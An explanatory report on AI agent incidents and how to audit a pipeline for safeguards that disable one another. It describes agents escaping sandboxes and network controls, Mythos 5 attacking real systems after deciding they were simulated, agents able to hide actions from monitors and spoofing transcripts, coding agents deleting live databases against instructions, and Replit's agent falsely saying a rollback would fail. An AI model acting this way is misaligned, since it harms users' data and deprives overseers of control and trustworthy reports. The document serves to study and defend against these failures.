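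This was a misconfiguration, but it also involved something close to a hidden interaction. With the classifiers off and the network open, the only safeguard left was the model's own reluctance to attack real systems. The prompt helped to disable that too, through a false statement about the internet that would have been harmless if true. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that everything around it was simulated.

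Mythos 5 obtained a security company's credentials through the company's own malware scanner. The model had published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour. The scanner automatically installs new packages to look for malware, and when it installed this one, the hidden code ran.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. That is plainly right for the open network. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but never stopped for that reason. An internal test model did stop when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, and it also has an obvious interest in how people classify them.

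### The training run that did not stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run used a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report. In its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

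When a model reached the internet during an OpenAI reinforcement learning run, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

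Whether this counts as a hidden interaction depends on why the automatic stop failed. If someone had left it off for that type of run, the failure was a misconfiguration. If another automatic feature had blocked or reset it, the failure was a clear case of a hidden interaction. In either case, the staff's confusion shows how an automatic stop can weaken its human fallback. People who expect a machine to stop a dangerous run can take its failure to do so as a sign that the run is safe, and so not press the button themselves.

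OpenAI had tried to prevent such hesitation. Its August report said that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. If that rule applied here, the run lasted about five times as long as it should have. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. Whether or not that design played any part in September, a reviewer who acknowledges an alert and then hesitates may have cancelled the automatic stop, because acknowledging the alert counts as answering it.

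The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, handled a similar situation better. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from an evaluation of an OpenAI model, in which the agent had also gone beyond the limits of the exercise. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations.

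After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is the closest laboratory finding to a disabled monitor, though it describes only what agents could have done. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

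### Coding agents that deleted data

Backups matter more in the incidents in which a coding agent destroyed its user's data. The best example of a hidden interaction comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account in April 2026:

1. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment and met a problem with its credentials.
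2. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, the hosting provider.
3. The agent tried to solve its problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the same command deleted them. The deletion took nine seconds.

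PocketOS's latest backup elsewhere was three months old. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old interface without the delay that Railway's website applied to deletions. Railway added the delay to the old interface and restored the data from its own disaster backups.

Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so anyone could have found this consequence, as with the valve motors at Fukushima Daiichi. A backup that is deleted with the original protects against a bad edit but not against deletion, and a customer who sees "backups: on" may not notice the difference.

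In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product and had told the agent to make no changes without permission. When Lemkin noticed the loss and asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback would not work. He tried one, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

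The agent had acted against a clear instruction, and nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. Its false report could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a user who believes the backup is unusable has no reason to try it. Lemkin could monitor the backup only through the agent that had caused the damage.

A third case involved Kiro, Amazon Web Services' coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes in December, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate an environment. For 13 hours, this disrupted a tool that customers in one region use to examine their costs. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the agent had the engineer's permissions, which were broad enough to bypass this requirement. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and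 that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon's classification is reasonable but incomplete. The permissions were wrong before the agent acted, but a control that is adequate for people may not be adequate for an agent that inherits their access. An engineer about to delete a live environment may well ask a colleague first, even if no rule requires it. The access controls had probably relied on that habit without anyone documenting it.

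### Sorting the cases

| Case | Safeguard expected to act | What happened to it | Who noticed | Main category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Sandbox; staff answering alerts | Agents got out; staff let the run continue | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Agent exceeding its limits |
| Anthropic | Network isolation | It was never in place | Anthropic, after 12 to 16 weeks | Misconfiguration |
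| OpenAI, September | Network controls; automatic stop | The controls had a gap; the stop did not act | Monitoring, within 15 minutes | Misconfiguration, then an agent exploiting it |
| PocketOS | Backups | The deletion removed them | The company | Hidden interaction |
| Replit | Instruction to change nothing | The agent ignored it | The user | Agent acting against instructions |
| Amazon | A second person's approval | The engineer's permissions avoided it | Amazon | Misconfiguration |

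Only in the PocketOS case did a configured feature clearly disable a backup. The September stop might be another example. In the remaining cases, the safeguard was absent, wrongly set, deliberately turned off or ignored.

The last column is a simplification, since PocketOS could appear under all three headings. The token was misconfigured, with more power than its owner realised. The agent also acted against its instructions, because Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands unless asked for. The category matters because each one suggests a different fix. A narrower token would have stopped this agent, but an employee with a legitimate token could still have deleted the data and its backups together. Better training would make such mistakes less frequent, but each one would still delete both. Keeping the backups where the command can't reach them would protect them no matter who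 gave the command or why.

The way to address a misconfiguration is to compare the actual setting with the intended one, and to do so again whenever something changes. Changing the design doesn't help if the design was right but the machine didn't match it. Anthropic's network was meant to be closed, but nobody had tested whether it was.

If the agent is at fault, training is part of the answer, but relying on it alone seems unwise. OpenAI says that its reward signal already penalised the behaviour it saw in September, but the agent did it anyway. An important limit therefore has to hold even when the agent works against it, which requires a control outside the agent's reach, such as a separate test database or a network that blocks the connection.

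The categories also interact, because an agent that tries many approaches will eventually find a misconfiguration or hidden interaction that a person would have missed. OpenAI's hundreds of agents had weeks to do this. Blaming the agent can leave the gap open for the next agent, and blaming the configuration can leave a model in use that will look for another gap.

### What an incident report should record

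*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for investigating incidents that separates three kinds of cause. *System* factors come from how the agent was built, such as its training data. *Contextual* factors come from the situation, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page. *Cognitive* factors are errors in how the agent handles the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

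Applied to Anthropic's case, the missing classifiers are a system factor, the open network and the false statement in the prompt are contextual, and the conclusion that real companies were simulated is cognitive. The framework makes an investigator look for all three before settling on one. It was designed for agent incidents in general, though, so someone looking for hidden interactions needs to add the state of every fallback and monitor. A useful report would contain at least the following:

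- the model, the harness, the tools and the permissions in force, including any that the agent inherited from a person
- the instructions as they stood in the agent's context at the time, after any automatic summary
- whether each safeguard that should have acted was on, off, absent or broken, and why
- separate times for the first harmful action, the first alert, the moment a person understood it, and the stop
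- for each backup, the result of trying to use it, and not only the agent's word
- for each log, whether the agent could write to it or delete from it

Measuring detection time and stopping time separately shows where the delay arose. In September, OpenAI detected the problem within minutes but took hours to stop it. Anthropic went months without detecting its problem, then stopped it on the day the review began. A single "time to resolve" figure would hide this difference, and the two companies needed different repairs.

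The entry on logs matters because agents can falsify the evidence. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Records from someone else's system are a good check. OpenAI connected its alert with the break-in partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

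METR would like investigations to go further. Its questions, listed by The Decoder, include whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause. The last question is hard to answer in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks, while METR, according to noze's summary, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Hiding the answers better would help with the first motive but might do little about the second. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower early one to establish the basic facts.

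Prompts, reasoning and browsing histories can contain private data or trade secrets, so public incident databases rarely include them. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a report should contain and what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. This approach still depends on somebody reporting the incident. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

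## Checking an AI agent pipeline

Before an incident reveals them, a team can look for safeguards that disable one another. The six steps here use the example of an invented online shop whose agent answers customers and issues refunds. The agent runs on a main language model, with a backup model at another provider. A guard checks each refund, the harness summarises long conversations, and an alert notifies a clerk when something breaks.

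### Step 1: List what acts and what protects

The team should make the list from the running code and settings, since a diagram may leave parts out.

| Part | What it does | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | Repeats any call that gets no answer within ten seconds | The harness |
| Switch to the backup | Sends all model calls to the second provider after three failures in a row | The gateway; an allowance at the second provider |
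| Summarising | Shortens a conversation that is too long for the model | A model, reached through the gateway |
| Refund guard | Asks a model whether a refund follows the shop's rules, such as one refund per order | A model, reached through the gateway; the conversation |
| Alert | Messages the clerk about an error, then hides all further errors for an hour | The shop's chat app |
| Clerk | Decides refunds by hand | The alert; five minutes per refund |

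Retrying is probably a default in some software library, and hiding errors for an hour is probably a setting in the alert service. The shop's staff may not remember choosing either, so they could easily leave both off the list.

The list should also show when each part last acted, because a job that never starts leaves no error in a log. Wu built, tested and registered a daily analysis job that never ran because nobody had added the line that scheduled it.

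### Step 2: Fill in the matrix

As in the AP600 matrix, each row is something that acts and each column is something it might disable or degrade. The conversation has its own column because both the agent and the guard depend on it.

| What acts | Backup model | Conversation | Refund guard | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | Uses up its allowance | None | Can pay an approved refund twice | None |
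| Switch to the backup | – | Triggers a summary, because the backup accepts less text | Changes the guard's model too | Starts the hour of hidden errors |
| Summarising | Uses up its allowance | Drops details | Can remove facts the guard needs | None |
| Refund guard | Uses up its allowance | None | – | None |
| Alert | Hides that the allowance is running out | None | Hides that the guard has stopped answering | – |

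The switch affects the conversation, and the conversation affects the guard. Following that chain shows how the shop can pay the same refund twice:

1. In a long conversation about several orders, a customer reports a broken lamp and gets $80 back.
2. The main provider fails. The gateway switches to the backup, and the clerk receives the message "main model down, backup running".
3. The backup accepts only half as much text, so the harness summarises the conversation. The summary mentions the broken lamp but not the refund.
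4. The customer asks whether everything is settled. The agent sees an open complaint and proposes an $80 refund.
5. The guard reads the same summary, finds no earlier refund and allows it.

No part has failed, so the alert has no error to report. Each part would also pass if tested alone. The guard blocks a second refund if the first is in the text, and the backup answers customers well.

The guard could look up the order in the payment system instead of relying on the conversation. Having the payment system refuse a second refund on any order would be safer still, and would also keep a retry from paying twice. But a customer with two broken lamps in one order would then have to wait for the clerk.

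### Step 3: Decide how each guard fails

Suppose the refund guard stops working for an hour, during which customers request 40 refunds. On an ordinary day, the guard blocks the 5% of requests that are improper. The clerk costs $30 an hour, or $2.50 per refund.

| | 38 refunds of up to $200, average $30 | 2 refunds above $200, average $600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard fails open: improper refunds | $57 | $60 |
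| Guard fails closed: clerk's time | $95 | $5 |

Failing open for small refunds and closed for large ones costs $62 an hour, compared with $117 for failing open for everything and $100 for failing closed for everything. Failing closed for everything would also leave 28 customers waiting, because the clerk can handle only 12 refunds an hour.

The improper share may rise above 5% while the guard is down, because people who notice that every refund goes through may ask for more. At 20%, failing open for small refunds would cost $228 an hour. The shop can limit this loss by letting the guard fail open only until $300 in unchecked refunds has gone through, which would take about 16 minutes at the usual rate.

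If the guard's program can't interpret a reply, it should treat that as a failure, just as it would if it got no reply. The payment system's rule of one refund per order doesn't need a decision about how to handle failures, because nobody can issue a refund while the payment system is down.

### Step 4: Inject faults, alone and together

Before each test, the team writes down what should happen and who should notice. It runs the tests on a copy of the pipeline with a fake payment system.

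| Fault | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| The main provider stops answering | The backup takes over and the clerk is told |
| The main provider fails halfway through a summary | The harness keeps the full conversation until it has a complete summary |
| The main provider and the refund guard both fail | The clerk receives both alerts |
| A refund goes through but its confirmation is lost | The retry doesn't pay again |
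| The payment system returns another order's data with a success code | The refund doesn't go through |

An outage is worth testing at several points during summarising. If the harness discards the old text before the summary is complete, the backup continues from an incomplete summary. If the harness saves the provider's error message as the summary, the backup may treat the message as something the customer wrote.

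The shop would fail the test in which the provider and the guard both go down, because the alert hides the second error and the clerk would not learn that small refunds were going out unchecked. A provider outage could cause both failures by itself, since the guard then runs on the backup model and the guard's program might be unable to interpret the replies. Hiding only repeats of the same error would fix the alert.

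Each test needs many runs because a language model's output can vary from run to run. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which agents write programs to process data tables. Khurana asked it the same 100 database questions three times, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. With two of the three models, it answered more than 20 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. As with the backup generator, it takes about 30 runs without a failure to rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence. Five faults make 20 ordered pairs, so testing every pair 30 times takes 600 runs, which a script can do overnight.

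### Step 5: Put an alarm outside the pipeline

The shop runs a small program at a different hosting company. It reads the list of refunds directly from the payment provider and phones the clerk if any order has two. It also runs a combined heartbeat and sabotage test every hour by posing as a customer and requesting a refund on a test order that has already been refunded. It phones the clerk if the agent pays or doesn't answer.

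The list of refunds would have shown the second payment for the lamp, because it doesn't depend on the conversation. The hourly test might have missed it, since a short conversation never needs a summary, so some of the test conversations should be long.

The outside program must also be monitored. A watchdog script in Wu's assistant stopped and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a later monitor for the same assistant that lost a day of observations when its computer was shut down. The monitor's watchdog ran on the same computer.

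### Step 6: Repeat the check after each change

A new model can break a harness that worked with the old one. Khurana's system requires models to write their code in a fixed form. On 105 scientific tasks, the system never crashed with DeepSeek's model but crashed on 40% of the tasks with GPT-4o, mostly because GPT-4o didn't follow the required form. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it crashed on about 32% of those tasks but on none of the 52 in another set. A model's record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence, and the shop has to test a new model on its own conversations.

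Changing the prompt can matter just as much. If someone adds "settle complaints in one message", the agent may propose refunds sooner. Updating the harness can restore a default that the team had turned off. Repairs can also cause new failures. Wu once fixed a silent failure with a retry function that then silently stopped about 20 scripts partway through.

Once the tests are automated, rerunning all of them is easier than deciding which ones a change affects. A provider may also update a model even if the shop changes nothing, so a few tests should run every day.

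### When an API answers the wrong question

The repair in step 2 makes the guard depend on the payment system's API, the interface other programs use to query it. An API may ignore part of a query and return a plausible but wrong answer with a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) measures how often this happens and how agents respond.

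The team sent queries with small mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query. ChEMBL, a chemical database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. The team could test long lists on 14 of the APIs, and six of those returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

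For the main experiment, the team built a catalogue of 400 records and wrote 36 questions, each asking how many records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a number. Its server could produce six faults:

- It drops the last condition.
- It ignores one field wherever it appears.
- It treats AND as OR.
- It ignores NOT.
- It never reports more than five.
- It adds one to the count.

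Each fault lasted for the whole run, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered every question twice under each fault. Without protection, they gave a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs.

A program can detect most of these faults by sending the API further queries. Suppose a shop has 80 broken lamps, 30 of them blue. If the API ignores the colour filter, it returns 80 for the blue lamps, 80 for the others and 80 for the total, which can't all be right. Dip and colleagues gave the results of such a check to a second language model, which acted as a judge and passed its verdict to the agent. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent still reported the flagged number.

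The team then varied what the judge knew and who acted on the result:

| Protection | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% |
| Judge without the check's results advises the agent | 71.7% |
| Judge without the check's results; harness blocks what it flags | 70.8% |
| Judge with the check's results advises the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge with the check's results; harness blocks what it flags | 6.1% |
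| Check warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Check warns the agent, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Harness withholds any number that fails the check | 1.7% |

### Warnings and enforced rules

The agents had processed the warnings. In a version of the test with a simpler check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Models seem to have a strong tendency to give a number when asked for one. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced errors on average, but error rates still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Giving similar permission without the check's results made almost no difference.

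Newer models had the same problem. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong numbers in 59% to 89% of runs without protection, and in at most 1.4% when the harness withheld the number. Withholding worked on all ten models in the study. A warning alone cut the rate to 11% for the Sol version but left it at 63% for Luna, so a team that relies on warnings could lose its protection by switching models.

How the harness enforces the rule also affects accuracy. In one variant, the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the suspect number visible. Agents then often tried other queries until one passed the check, and reported that count. With this variant, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and almost 25% were wrong for one model.

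Withholding mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. With a fault present, 95.8% of the runs ended in "cannot be determined", and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, withholding gives a better total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2. For six fault types that the team wrote after finishing the design, the threshold is about 0.5. In the shop, a missing answer means the clerk handles the refund, which costs $2.50, while a wrong answer may cost $80.

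Agents can sometimes recover if the harness reports what was wrong. The team gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly changed. With the full set of checks, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Rejecting any filter name missing from the API's published list did equally well alone, so the shop should probably start with that check.

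Retrying is a poor substitute. Sending every call twice helped with faults that cleared after a call or two, but not with lasting ones. In a separate set of tasks, it also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

The 1.7% figure applies to faults the check was designed to detect. For the six later fault types, withholding cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An API that gives false but consistent answers to every question defeats the check almost completely. The team was also testing its own invention, although it wrote down 39 predictions before the planned runs and reported the 13 that failed.

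Blocking is still not always right. Dip and colleagues withhold a result only if it breaks a rule that any correct API must satisfy. If a check relies on learned patterns of normal results, it may be wrong, so the harness only warns. Similarly, the shop can set the payment system to refuse a second refund, but it can refer a customer's doubtful story to the clerk.

### Should the monitor be a rule or a model?

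Khurana argues for fixed rules because a model that judges its own code will miss any failure it doesn't recognise, while a rule gives the same result on the same data and needs no model call. In Khurana's system, a monitor without a language model checks the data after every step. It warns if a step loses 30% of the rows or the table grows more than fivefold, and treats a 90% loss as critical.

In one example, the system had to combine three files of geomagnetic measurements that had no column headings. The generated program used the first row of data as headings, and merging the files produced a table 260 times too large. The program raised no error, but the limit on growth caught the problem.

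Khurana's results partly support using models as monitors. On eight selected tasks, a single model call that judged whether the final answer was plausible led to the correction of three of the five wrong answers and made none of the three correct ones wrong. A row count could not have detected an average taken over the wrong column. However, on 100 simple database questions, the system answered 61% correctly when a model criticised the agents' plans and 68% without the critic, apparently because the criticism led to needless rewriting. None of the experiments turned off the rule-based monitor, so the case for it rests on the argument and examples like the geomagnetic files.

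Wu's later monitor combines rules with a language model. Five rules check the assistant's output for known signs of trouble, such as error codes. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quotation. Wu added this requirement after the model called a complete document "truncated" because it had received only the first 2,000 characters.

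In tests, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of the four sound texts, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. The model can't catch the failures they miss, because it normally reads only texts that a rule has flagged. 16 of the assistant's 24 past incidents had left no sign in the output, so no monitor that reads only the output could have caught them.

The shop should use rules for anything it can state exactly, such as one refund per order or a daily limit, and let those rules block refunds. A model is better suited to judging whether a customer's story fits the order. It should read a random sample of conversations, including those that no rule has flagged, and report suspicious ones to the clerk. It also needs the payment record, because a model that sees only the summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out. Running it at a third provider would keep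 one outage from disabling both the agent and its monitor.

### Signs of a check done only on paper

While being developed, Wu's monitor had ten silent failures of its own. Several of them show what a reviewer should look for:

- *A setting that nobody has tried.* The monitor had a switch from "report only" to "active", but the program that started it never loaded the file containing the switch.
- *A label without an effect.* On the first active day, the reports stated that the monitor's findings affected the quality scores. The scores were the same as before, because the findings arrived too late to be included.
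- *A status that can't be bad.* If the monitor failed to write its daily report, it still recorded "ok".

Wu found the broken switch by checking that it worked before relying on it. People found the others by reviewing the code or reading the reports sceptically. The monitor's normal operation did not fully reveal any of the ten.

Many passed tests are weak evidence if they share the programmer's assumptions. In one of Wu's earlier incidents, 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the live system never produced. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of how insecure code can pass its tests, reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded agent runs.

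A month without false alarms also proves little if there were no alarms at all. Wu's monitor raised none in its first 12 recorded days of active use. Wu had decided beforehand how to handle such a result, and reported the monitor's accuracy as undefined rather than perfect.

At the shop, a reviewer should be suspicious of a matrix without test dates or a test record with no failures. The quickest check is to choose a cell and ask the team to cause that interaction on the test copy. The reviewer can also ask the team to turn off the refund guard and request a second refund on the same order. If the outcome is the same with the guard on and off, the test doesn't show that the guard works. The payment system may be refusing the second refund under its own rule, so the team should repeat the test with that rule off too.
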